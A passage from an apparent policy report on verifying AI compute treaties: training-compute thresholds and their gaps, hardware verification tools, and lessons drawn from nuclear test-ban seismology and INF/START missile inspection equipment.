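| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> | The law presumes "systemic risk" and adds duties | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10<sup>26</sup> | Developers report to the government | Revoked |
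| California's SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> | Developers publish safety information | Enacted 2025 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10<sup>26</sup> | Developers publish safety information | Amended 2026 |
| MIRI draft, new models | 10<sup>24</sup> | Ban | Proposal |
| MIRI draft, further training of existing models | 10<sup>23</sup> | Ban | Proposal |
| MIRI draft, smaller runs | 10<sup>22</sup> | Approval and monitoring | Proposal |

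Developers had already passed the draft's main limit. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10<sup>24</sup> by mid-2025. Developers planning a run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would have to submit their code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a declared, monitored facility.

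Lawmakers expected to revise their thresholds. SB 53, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a state department to recommend updates to the definition every year from January 2027. The department must consider whether outsiders could verify which models the definition covers. Under MIRI's draft, the head of a technical body could change a threshold immediately if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's council approved it, and either the United States or China could veto it.

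### Cheaper training for the same capability

Better algorithms and better data let developers reach the same capability with less computation every year. If the amount needed falls *r*-fold each year, a model that takes *T* operations today will take *T* / *r*<sup>*t*</sup> after *t* years. For a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a threefold yearly fall and three years, this gives

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ 3<sup>3</sup> ≈ 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

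Governments that set the limit today would have to lower it to that figure after three years to keep prohibiting the same capability. If they left it at 10<sup>26</sup>, developers could by then legally train models as capable as those that would take 2.7 × 10<sup>27</sup> today.

MIRI's draft assumes the threefold rate, which comes from a 2024 study. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates a similar rate, about 3.5-fold, from the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. Its margin of error is roughly 2-fold to 37-fold. Other recent estimates are much higher.

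| Yearly fall in computation needed | Source of the rate | Equivalent of a 10<sup>26</sup> limit after 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | MIRI draft | 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 3.5-fold | *Forecasting AI Time Horizon* | 2.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 10<sup>23</sup> |
| 60-fold | MIRI's later estimate | 4.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> |

The tenfold figure comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which gives an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold. Its author attributes the uncertainty mainly to a shortage of good data, since developers often do not publish how much computation they used. The highest figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by Aaron Scher, who also co-wrote the draft that assumes a threefold rate. He tracked the model that reached each level of capability with the least training compute,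 and averaging the same data differently gives 16-fold.

At the threefold rate, a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train today would need only 10<sup>22</sup> after about four years, and so would escape monitoring under the draft. At the tenfold rate, this would take only two years.

A treaty might slow this progress, however, because the draft would also restrict research on better training methods, and some past gains may have depended on training runs getting larger. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its extrapolated efficiency gains to two innovations that help more at larger scales. If that is right, a cap on training would also slow the fall in computation needed. But the study's experiments used at most about 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, and its results for large models are extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI notes that models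 improved over the preceding year without much growth in training computation, which better data probably explains more easily.

### Capability that the count misses

Governments could in principle lower the threshold as training comes to need less compute. This works less well for capability gained at inference, because training has already finished by then. A model can produce several answers and choose among them, or work through a problem at greater length. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, cite a model with only 4 billion weights that matched larger reasoning models this way. Developers can also add software tools, or have several copies of a model work together.

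In Ansari's hypothetical case, a capability that would need 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training needs only 10<sup>24</sup> with enough extra compute at inference. Neither the EU Act nor the revoked US order covers that extra compute, and California's definition counts only training. The gap may be less serious if dangerous amounts of inference need large clusters. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that a treaty might already monitor such clusters.

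Reinforcement learning after pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of data) causes a different problem. Legislators can add it to the count with a single clause, as the California law and the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act do, but verifying it is harder. Much of the work resembles inference, because the model has to produce many attempts at each task. The existing tests for false training records do not cover reinforcement learning, so the verification tools still need new research.

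Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The new model benefits from the computation spent on the original, but a threshold that counts only the new run leaves that computation out. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the original's capabilities with about 3% of the training computation. At that ratio, a near-copy of a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. New York's original law also covered models distilled from frontier models, but the 2026 amendment dropped them, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

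Fine-tuning an existing model takes even less computation, typically less than 1% of what the original training used, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). MIRI's separate 10<sup>23</sup> limit for existing models is meant to allow small changes to them and prevent large ones.

Spreading training over many sites makes the run harder to find, though it does not reduce the computation. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 and can perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations in about a week, by the draft's figures. Twenty-four such clusters could complete a 10<sup>24</sup> run in about a month if the slow connections between them caused no delay. The equipment would cost about $12 million, and each cluster alone would be small enough to escape monitoring. The draft forbids linking clusters to evade the limit, but inspectors would first have to discover the link. Barnett suggests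 limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering their permitted size, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Lowering the size limit would bring more owners under inspection, and a competent state might disguise the traffic.

### The claims proposed in 2026

Claims about how developers use their chips have joined the training threshold as possible things to verify. Amodo gives three examples of claims that could help governments slow AI research done by AI:

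- certain chips run only inference, not training;
- the model running on certain chips, for example inside an AI company, is a specific one that has passed agreed tests;
- training follows agreed code and data.

None of these specifies a number of operations. A developer could break all three while staying under a training threshold, or comply with all three while exceeding it, so a tool that only counted operations would be little help in checking compliance with them.

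The new emphasis on inference comes from the concern about automated research. A company that already had a model able to do AI research could make rapid progress by running it, without another large training run. Inference also needs far less hardware. Barnett estimates that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a single cluster of a few chips can run it. A treaty on inference might therefore have to cover small clusters that a treaty on training could ignore.

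The threshold still has supporters. Barnett's own plan for restraining AI, published in August 2026, is built around one. Daley's main case is a US-Chinese agreement to declare and monitor training runs above a certain size. He thinks this is defensible in the near term because a large run requires visible amounts of chips and power, and can produce evidence before the model is complete. But he regards the threshold as a source of warning, not a permanent measure of capability, and expects that governments will have to adapt it. Amodo's list is provisional too. The target has mostly been broadened rather than replaced, and researchers in 2023 could not have known which additions would matter.

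### Which tools survived

In reply to the objection, Janet Egan argues in the Center for Humane Technology interview that uncertainty about the rules is a reason to prepare the technology early. She says that AI could develop in many ways and that experts are still discovering the risks, so nobody can specify the right rule yet. But many possible rules concern how people use AI chips, so engineers can improve the chips' secure components now and adapt them once governments agree on a rule. She adds that nuclear inspectors had techniques ready when governments reached a consensus.

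Tim Fist says in the same interview that an agreement to keep dangerous models from criminals and an agreement to slow AI development could use much of the same technology. Barnett likewise thinks that slowing or steering AI would need largely the same infrastructure as halting it.

Comparing the main tools with the old threshold and the three newer claims gives a rough test of Egan's argument. The ratings are judgements based on how each tool works. A "yes" means the tool could contribute to a check, though it may not be ready or sufficient alone.

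| Tool | Total training computation | Chips run only inference | Served model is the tested one | Training follows agreed code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and location checks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attestation of software and weights | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Network taps | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Recomputation | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Proofs of training | Yes | No | No | Yes |
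| Chips that can only run models | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Counters of total operations | Yes | No | No | No |

Registers remained useful after the change because inspectors still need to know which chips a claim covers. Attestation also remained useful, since a chip that can sign a hash of its software and weights could help show that a company was running the model it had tested. Recomputation needs more adaptation because inspectors checking a claim about a served model would rerun a sample of its answers instead of segments of its training. They could keep the trusted facility and the method of random selection, but would need new software and new allowances for numerical noise.

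The more specialised tools were less useful once the target moved. An operation counter can help verify only a limit on computation, although flexible hardware could later load a different rule. Zero-knowledge proofs of training are still useful for checking agreed code, but they would not show what a finished model was doing. Chips that can only run models would help verify the inference-only claim, but not a limit on AI research done by AI.

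Even a verification method that still works for smaller training runs may require much more inspection. If the runs worth finding shrank 27-fold, as in the worked example, inspectors using Shavit's random checks would need to check about 27 times as many chips. Shavit's estimate would rise from 232,000 chips a year to about 6.3 million, and from 232 inspectors to about 6,300. This assumes that total computing power stays the same, although it is growing quickly.

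Security also limits Egan's argument. Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or control inference and found that commercial technology already existed to support 15 of them. None was adequate against a highly capable state running the models itself. General-purpose components are therefore likely to fit a future treaty, but they are not currently secure enough for one.

In the simple model, the chance of fit, *q*, seems high for registers, attestation and the basic equipment for recomputation, and much lower for counters and other tools tied to one rule. This supports early work on shared components more than on complete systems. However, these estimates rest only on a comparison with proposals, which governments may reject or rewrite.

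Egan acknowledges that engineers are still working out how to use the chips' secure areas to support particular claims. Some of that work depends on decisions they can't make alone. To verify that a company is running a tested model, governments would have to agree on the tests, the chips covered and how much the company could change the model before retesting it. Amodo is partly asking for these decisions when it asks companies and governments to say which claims matter most. Until somebody makes them, Amodo's engineers can improve the taps and test the recomputation system, but they have to guess which claim the finished system should check.

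## The nuclear test ban: seismology before and after the politics

Advocates of early verification research cite the nuclear test ban more than any other precedent. Scientists began formal international work on detecting secret tests in 1958, but governments did not adopt a ban on all tests until 1996. Some of the research took place during negotiations and some while no government was negotiating, so the case shows how much demand from negotiators affected the research.

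### The 1958 conference

In the 1950s most nuclear tests took place in the atmosphere, and fear of radioactive fallout created public pressure for a ban. In September 1957 the United States carried out Rainier, the first underground test to contain all its radioactive products. Its explosive yield was 1.7 kilotons, equal to 1,700 tons of TNT. Underground tests spread little fallout but were much harder to detect.

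*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes how the United States wanted a system of controls before any agreement, while the Soviet Union wanted the agreement first because it suspected that inspectors would be spies. When President Eisenhower proposed a meeting of technical experts, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev at first refused, arguing that a test ban was a political matter and not a scientific one.

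Khrushchev soon changed his mind, and the Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. According to Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, a single Western team from four countries faced separate delegations from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania. They agreed fairly easily on how to detect tests in the air and under water. For underground tests they had data from only one nuclear explosion, Rainier, and three different proposals for a control network:

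- The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 posts and thought that existing earthquake stations could cover underground tests.
- Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of underground events of one kiloton or more would take about 650 stations.
- The British delegation proposed 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismometers, and ten ships. It expected this network to identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more.

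The conference recommended a network based on the British proposal. The Soviets estimated that it would leave 20 events a year unidentified, and the Americans estimated 100. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of these events, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* says each team might have to search 40 to 80 square miles. The experts did not settle who could order an inspection. The West wanted one for every unidentified event, and the Soviet Union wanted a veto.

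### Why explosions looked like earthquakes

The experts relied on P-waves, which travel through the Earth's interior and reach a distant station before any other seismic wave. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the ground at every station should first move up. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, and at some stations the ground should first move down.

This method works only if the first movement is clear. In practice the P-wave often grows gradually out of background noise, so nobody can tell which way the ground moved first. The West also worried about relying on stations run by the country under suspicion, since swapping a few wires would make an upward movement look like a downward one.

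In January 1959, American negotiators told their Soviet counterparts that, based on tests in Nevada the previous October, the proposed network would identify 90% of events only above about 20 kilotons, rather than the five estimated earlier. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that the Soviet Union and China would have 100 to 500 earthquakes a year that looked like five-kiloton explosions.

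By the early 1970s seismologists knew that the true number was about zero. Romney had estimated that about 20,000 earthquakes a year worldwide reached magnitude 4, but a later figure was about 7,500. Such a network could also detect smaller events than he had thought. Government experts had very few measurements, and their early assessment was far too pessimistic.

### Project Vela

In March 1959 a panel led by the physicist Lloyd Berkner recommended spending about $18 million a year on better seismology, when the United States was spending about $0.7 million a year on the whole field. The Defense Department started the programme, Project Vela, that September. By 1970 it had spent $202 million on seismology, according to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997). That is roughly $2 billion at today's prices. The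 Survival and Flourishing Fund's $4.1 million for flexible AI hardware in 2024 is far smaller.

Vela paid for a worldwide network of about 125 standard seismograph stations, which also helped geologists develop the theory of plate tectonics. Researchers found that putting seismometers in deep boreholes made them five to ten times more sensitive. They also found that the Soviet Union had about 40 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75, not 100.

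These findings affected the negotiations. In 1960 and 1961 the United States wanted about 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory. By August 1962 Vela's data suggested that only 10 to 15 Soviet events a year above magnitude 4.75 would remain unidentified, and American and British delegates said they would accept fewer inspections. After the Cuban Missile Crisis that October, the United States lowered its request to between eight and ten.

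Other results reduced confidence in seismic monitoring. In December 1961 the United States exploded a three-kiloton device in a salt dome in New Mexico, at a depth of about 350 metres. Seismologists used its signals to estimate a depth of 130 kilometres, deep enough that they would have classified the explosion as an earthquake. The test also showed that seismic waves travel through the crust at different speeds in different regions, so locating an event accurately would require corrections for each region.

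### Three inspections or seven

By early 1963 Khrushchev was offering three inspections a year and the United States was asking for seven. Each number was a government's judgement about how much uncertainty it could accept, and Daley points out that neither came from a seismologist. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures. Khrushchev still feared espionage. Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, and opposition to a complete ban was growing in Congress.

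The treaty that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. It did not provide for inspectors or an international monitoring network, so each government would rely on its own equipment. The first Vela satellites, which carried sensors to detect nuclear explosions, went into orbit that October. *Vela*, a history by DARPA, which ran the project, describes the satellites as support for the treaty.

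Some of Vela's tools suited the treaty partly because the three governments had limited it to tests they could already detect. Over the next three decades, states carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, which the treaty did not ban, or about one a week.

Seismologists solved much of the identification problem soon afterwards. Surface waves, which travel along the Earth's surface, are much weaker from an underground explosion than from an earthquake with P-waves of the same size. A study published in June 1963, six weeks before the final treaty talks, compared 35 explosions with more than 100 earthquakes and found that most of the earthquakes had surface waves 5 to 10 times larger than the strongest from any explosion. Seismologists could therefore compare the two kinds of wave instead of looking for the first movement.

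Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard the United States wanted in 1963, although nobody had built the Geneva network. This is good evidence for the argument from lead times, because the main technical obstacle to a complete ban disappeared a few years too late. But an earlier start would have been difficult, because the research needed recordings of underground nuclear explosions, and the first such explosion took place only in 1957.

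The history of the test ban is also good evidence that a treaty does not necessarily follow once the tools are ready. Governments briefly considered a complete ban again in the late 1970s, but they did not begin the negotiations that produced one until 1994. The greatest improvements in monitoring also came after the 1963 talks, when the United States wanted to know what the Soviet Union was testing underground. It funded the research to gather intelligence, and a treaty could later use the results.

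### How "adequate" verification became a political question

The political scientist Nancy Gallagher has written a history of the politics of nuclear verification. In Daley's summary, Gallagher argues that measurements can establish how small an explosion a network will detect, how often it will raise false alarms and what cheating would cost, but not how much remaining risk a government should accept.

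The dispute over muffled explosions is the clearest example of her argument. In 1959 Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that a state could hide a test by exploding the bomb in a very large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. The surrounding rock would spring back instead of breaking, and the seismic signal would be up to 300 times weaker. The Berkner panel thought that a tenfold reduction in apparent yield was more likely.

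Those figures implied very different limits on the size of test a country could hide. If a network could reliably detect an ordinary one-kiloton explosion, a tenfold reduction would hide tests of up to about 10 kilotons, and a 300-fold reduction up to about 300 kilotons, many times the power of the Hiroshima bomb.

Experiments supported the theory but did not settle how useful muffling would be to a cheat. Small chemical explosions in cavities confirmed that muffling worked, with a reduction by a factor of less than 300. The United States planned a cavity for a 100-ton explosion, expecting it to take a year and cost $3.2 million, but spent more than that before construction began. A cheat would also have had to keep the digging secret.

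Opponents of a ban emphasised the largest possible reduction and argued that any chance of undetected cheating was unacceptable, while supporters emphasised the difficulty of the work and the consequences of being caught. Both sides relied on real technical findings. Better detection did not end the argument. In 1962 a panel under Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defence, estimated that the proposed system could detect tests of 1.5 to 3 kilotons in a common type of Nevada rock. Nitze said that the Soviet Union could still study most of the important principles of weapons development with tests below that limit.

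Research on cheating also damaged relations between the delegations. Hans Bethe, a physicist who favoured a ban, helped present the cavity theory to the Soviet experts and recalled that they "seemed stunned". Soviet officials asked why a country that wanted a treaty was inventing ways to break it. But somebody has to look for ways around a verification system to test it. For AI, Daley recommends agreeing in advance which kinds of attack to test, having independent teams repeat the tests and publishing the range of uncertainty, so that opponents cannot easily revive the same dispute whenever an agreement is close.

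### The 1974 treaty and the 1988 experiment

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. They signed it long before they settled how to verify it, and neither ratified it until 1990. In the meantime, both said they would respect the limit.

To verify a complete ban, seismologists had to distinguish explosions from earthquakes. Under the 1974 treaty, they already knew that the event was an explosion and had to estimate its yield instead. The same stations could do both, but the yield estimate depended on the rock at the test site.

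Richards and Zavales give formulas that researchers later worked out for the two countries' main test sites. For a yield of *Y* kilotons, the magnitude is approximately

- Nevada: 3.92 + 0.81 log<sub>10</sub> *Y*
- Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan: 4.45 + 0.75 log<sub>10</sub> *Y*.

A legal test of 150 kilotons at Semipalatinsk would therefore have a magnitude of about 6.08. An analyst using the Nevada formula would estimate its yield at about 470 kilotons, three times the limit. American analysts knew they needed a correction but disagreed about its size. During the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probable violations.

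The Soviet Union had reported in 1960 that 660 tons of TNT, exploded underground in what is now Kyrgyzstan, produced seismic waves as strong as those from a five-kiloton explosion in Nevada. Latter rejected the report because it lacked the details needed to confirm it, but seismologists would now expect that result.

The two governments dealt with this mistrust by measuring tests together. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each side brought its own instruments to the other's test site and measured a nuclear explosion there, in Nevada in August and at Semipalatinsk in September. The American method used a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the wave's speed indicated the yield. The explosions also gave seismologists known yields for calibrating their records.

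The experiment took place less than a year after the governments decided to hold it. American laboratories already used the cable method on their own tests, so the delay since 1974 had much more to do with politics than with engineering. By 1988 relations had improved enough that each country's inspectors were also visiting the other's missile sites. In June 1990 the governments signed a protocol that allowed on-site measurement of larger tests, and the treaty came into force that December.

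### The Group of Scientific Experts

A separate international effort had begun in 1976. In *The GSE Story*, Console (2025) traces it to two Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman. After an expert meeting in Geneva in July 1973, they concluded that occasional meetings would achieve little and that a permanent group needed a mandate from governments.

On 22 July 1976 the Geneva disarmament conference created the Group of Scientific Experts to specify an international system for detecting and locating seismic events, including its stations, communications and data centres. The group's mandate did not cover negotiating a ban. Dahlman, who chaired the group from 1983, writes in *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons* (2013) that the mandate was also limited to seismology for political reasons.

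The members came from both sides of the Cold War and from neutral countries. Romania was the only member of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, at the first session in August 1976. The Soviet Union and its other allies joined within about a year, alongside the United States, Britain, West Germany, India, Pakistan, Egypt and others. Chinese experts were taking part by 1986.

The group had the basic design ready in 1978, with more than 50 stations, a system for exchanging data, and international centres to process it. It spent most of the next 18 years testing and improving this design, including through three large trials.

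| Trial | Participation | Data exchanged | Data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 75 stations in 37 countries | Mainly times and sizes of signals | Moscow, Stockholm and Washington |
| 1991 | Similar | Full digital recordings as well, on an experimental basis | The same three and Canberra |
| 1995–2000 | 43 primary and 90 auxiliary stations; 60 countries | Continuous digital data from primary stations | One, near Washington |

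Much of the improvement came from technology that others had developed. In the 1970s, national centres sent short summaries by telex at 80 bits a second. By 1991 they could exchange about three megabytes a day by satellite, including full recordings. The group could have agreed on procedures earlier, but the final system would not have run on 1978 equipment.

Negotiations on a complete ban opened in January 1994, and the third trial began a year later. The treaty adopted the group's two-level network almost unchanged. The group had planned about 50 primary stations that send data continuously and about 100 auxiliary stations that send it on request, and the treaty lists 50 and 120. The trial's data centre also passed its analysis software to the treaty organisation in Vienna, in a series of releases that ended in early 2002. Many of the group's experts later worked there.

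The earlier research suited the treaty's seismic monitoring well but did not cover everything the treaty needed. Of the treaty's 321 monitoring stations, 151 use other methods to detect sound in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air, or airborne radioactive material. Dahlman writes that detection of low-frequency sound and of radioactive gases was at an early stage during the negotiations. The seismic network served as a model for organising these systems, but they needed different instruments.

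### Nearly three decades of construction

The treaty required its monitoring system to be working on the day the treaty came into force. The secretariat of the CTBTO, the organisation preparing to implement the treaty, started work in March 1997. By the end of 2025, almost 29 years later, 293 of the 321 stations were fully certified, eight more were installed, and work had not started on 13, according to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

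Progress slowed sharply towards the end. Corden counted sensors at 280 sites by about 2013, so the organisation completed only 21 more in the next 12 years. The remaining delay depends heavily on host governments. The CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) credits political agreements and outreach for recent progress in countries that had previously made little or none.

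The total budget from 1997 to 2025 was about $3.1 billion, according to the same document. Only $558 million of this was for installing and upgrading stations. The rest paid for running and maintaining the network, processing its data and preparing for inspections, among other work. Research before a treaty is therefore a small part of what a monitoring system eventually costs.

The status of the stations also gives a rough test of whether preparation helped. By the end of 2025, 91% of the seismic stations were certified, as were 90% of the stations for low-frequency sound and 91% of those for radioactive material, although the expert group had not spent 20 years on those technologies, as it had on seismology. Only 26 of the 40 systems for detecting radioactive gases were certified. Preparation made little difference to how much of the network existed after 29 years. It probably mattered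 more in the first years, when the seismic part already had working stations, software and trained staff.

### A working system for a treaty not in force

The Geneva conference needed consensus and failed to reach it. Negotiations there ended on 9 August 1996, according to *30 years later* (2026) by IPPNW, an international group of doctors against nuclear weapons. Supporters took the text to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September.

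Thirty years later, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has still not come into force. It cannot do so until 44 named states have all ratified it, and nine of them have not. By September 2026, 188 states had signed it and 179 had ratified it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the nine holdouts. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

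The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. Opponents argued that other countries could cheat undetected, but they also feared that the ban would prevent the United States from modernising its weapons. Corden adds that senators needed assurance that existing weapons would remain reliable without tests. Better seismometers could not have resolved either concern about the American arsenal.

The monitoring system has been useful anyway. It detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, the only nuclear tests this century. States have carried out fewer than 12 tests in the past three decades, compared with more than 2,000 since 1945. This restraint may not last. Lederer (2026) reports in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that the United States and Russia threatened in late 2025 to resume testing. The United States had not done so by September 2026.

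One part of the system, international inspection of suspicious events, cannot operate until the treaty comes into force. The inspections that Kennedy and Khrushchev argued about in 1963 are still unavailable, even though the CTBTO has developed equipment and trained people for them.

### Lead time, demand and fit

| Period | Time taken | Who wanted the work | Fit with the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
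| 1958–1963 | 5 years, too short to identify underground tests reliably | Three governments in negotiations | Good for the partial ban, which left those tests out |
| 1963 to the late 1960s | About 10 years from Vela's start to the standard wanted in 1963 | Mainly the US government, to monitor Soviet tests | Good for a complete ban that nobody signed |
| 1974–1990 | 16 years from signature to ratification; joint experiment in under a year | Two governments, with serious effort only from the late 1980s | Partial at first, because the limit required measurements of yield |
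| 1976–1996 | 2 years for the basic design, then 18 of tests and improvements | A disarmament conference, mostly without negotiations on a ban | Good for seismology, which supplied just over half the stations |
| 1997–2025 | Nearly 29 years to certify 91% of stations | States that had signed | Good, but without inspections |

The Group of Scientific Experts is the best evidence in this history that shared tests before an agreement can be worthwhile. Experts from rival states produced a design that was kept in the treaty, and the negotiators of 1994 did not have to begin by arguing about whether a global network was possible. The 1988 experiment also supports joint testing, although in that case the treaty already existed and lacked only verification.

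The group also worked for more than 17 years before negotiations on the ban opened, so it could succeed at a slow pace. In the simple model, if the design and trials needed five years at full speed, work at 30% of that speed would have finished in just under 17 years. Supporters of early research on AI verification worry that an opening for a treaty could come much sooner. If it came in three years, research at the same pace would complete less than one year's worth of full-speed work.

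The experts also had government support. Dahlman credits their success to long mandates, stable leadership and a formal link to the disarmament conference, which made it easier for states to pay for stations and trials. The group met for only four weeks a year, but hundreds of people worked on its systems in their own countries between meetings. Daley calls the group an imperfect model for AI because its work took two decades and relied on existing arms-control institutions. An AI version would first need a body that could give American and Chinese engineers a common mandate, and governments willing to fund their work between meetings.

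## Missiles and warheads: equipment built with and without a treaty to serve

Inspectors who check missiles and warheads usually need equipment at the rival's own sites, whereas seismologists can detect a nuclear test from outside the country. Missile and warhead inspection is therefore a closer parallel to monitoring AI data centres. Between 1986 and 2002, engineers worked on three kinds of inspection equipment: an X-ray machine for a treaty already in force, missile tags for a treaty under negotiation, and a plutonium checker that no treaty required.

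### The X-ray machine at Votkinsk

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned a class of American and Soviet ground-launched missiles. In the Center for Humane Technology interview, Tim Fist said that the two countries developed an X-ray scanner called CargoScan together and that it made the treaty possible.

The scanner had to distinguish the SS-20 missile, which the treaty banned, from the SS-25, which it allowed. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25. Both travelled in similar canisters on similar railcars, and their first stages looked alike. But the SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07 metres, a difference that an X-ray could reveal without anyone opening the canister.

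The fullest account is Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (1993), the official history of the US inspection agency. In the chapter that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) republished as *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, Harahan writes that Soviet negotiators proposed letting American inspectors use imaging devices at the plant. The treaty's inspection protocol, also on the FAS site, allowed inspectors to install "non-damaging image producing equipment" at the plant's exit but did not specify a machine. Inspectors could also look inside canisters eight times a year.

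Some laboratory work came before the treaty. In 1986 the Pentagon urgently asked Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, for a full-scale demonstration of how to monitor a missile factory, according to Sandia's *Verification of Arms Control Treaties* (1989). Sandia built one in three months, with scales, cameras and infrared beams that measured passing vehicles. It became the prototype for the American equipment at Votkinsk. Sandia's description of the site does not mention an X-ray machine, and it is unclear when work on the scanner began.

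| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1986 | Sandia builds its demonstration site |
| 8 December 1987 | The two leaders sign the treaty |
| 1 June 1988 | The treaty enters into force |
| 2 July 1988 | The first American inspectors arrive at Votkinsk |
| June 1989 | Inspectors are using cameras and infrared beams, but CargoScan's buildings are unfinished |
| 21 December 1989 | The two governments agree on detailed rules for CargoScan |
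| January 1990 | Engineers install the X-ray source |
| End of March 1990 | Inspectors begin scanning missiles under agreed procedures |

CargoScan came into use nearly 28 months after the treaty was signed and 22 months after it entered into force. Until then, inspectors measured missiles by hand and relied on their right to open some canisters.

Much of the delay came from construction and approvals. In June 1989, Soviet officials still had to approve the technical documents, Soviet engineers had to finish the buildings, and the Americans had to deliver and test the equipment, according to the FAS text of the history. Even after installation, Soviet officials objected to the safety procedures, the storage of data on magnetic tape and the rules for joint operation. In March 1990 they sent three missiles out of the plant unscanned. The US secretary of state protested, and experts from both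 countries spent five days at Votkinsk working out a solution, according to a later part of the chapter.

Fist's claim is too strong, since the treaty had been in force for almost two years before the scanner worked. The United States also did most of the development, although the Soviet side prepared the site and had to approve the system. But the prospect of a scanner probably did matter. Elsewhere in the FAS text, Harahan writes that the United States signed and ratified the treaty intending to use the scanner, and did not consider its monitoring at Votkinsk fully operational without it.

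This case suggests that governments negotiating an AI treaty could agree on a kind of equipment and finish it later, if inspectors have an acceptable substitute in the meantime. Inspectors at Votkinsk could open canisters while the scanner was unfinished, but inspectors in a data centre might need to read code, which a government may be less willing to allow. Earlier research on the scanner might have saved some time, but a joint trial would probably have saved more, because it could have revealed the Soviet objections before the first missile was waiting at the gate.

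### Tags for missiles

Under the INF Treaty, a single newly built SS-20 would have been a violation. START, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, limited longer-range missiles instead of banning them, so an inspector who saw a mobile missile could not tell whether it was permitted or extra. If every permitted missile had a tag that nobody could copy or move, one untagged missile would prove a violation.

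Sandia's solution was the reflective particle tag:

1. Someone paints a patch of clear plastic onto the missile. The plastic contains thousands of tiny crystals of hematite, a shiny iron oxide, which set at random positions and angles.
2. A reader lights the patch from 20 directions in turn and photographs the reflections.
3. At a later inspection, the reader takes the same photographs again, and a computer calculates how closely they match the originals.
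4. If the score is above a set threshold, the inspector accepts the tag as genuine.

A forger would have to reproduce the position and angle of the crystals. For a later version of the reader, the designers set the threshold so that the chance of accepting a false tag, or of rejecting a genuine one, was less than one in a million.

#### Six years of development

Jim Fuller, who managed part of the programme for the US Department of Energy, gives its history in *US START TID Development Program* (2006). Sandia began work in the mid-1980s, during the START negotiations. In 1988 or 1989 another weapons laboratory, Lawrence Livermore, secretly tested the first tag for the US military leadership and defeated it. The government then expanded the programme to seven laboratories and had them attack one another's designs. It spent $30 million over six years.

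Some tags used paint or optical fibres, and others used electronics. An ultrasonic tag used sound to read the random structure inside the missile's casing, much as a scanner reads a fingerprint, so nothing had to be added to the missile. Fuller says that this design and an improved version of Sandia's painted tag passed the government's review, and that the Defense Department prepared both for use.

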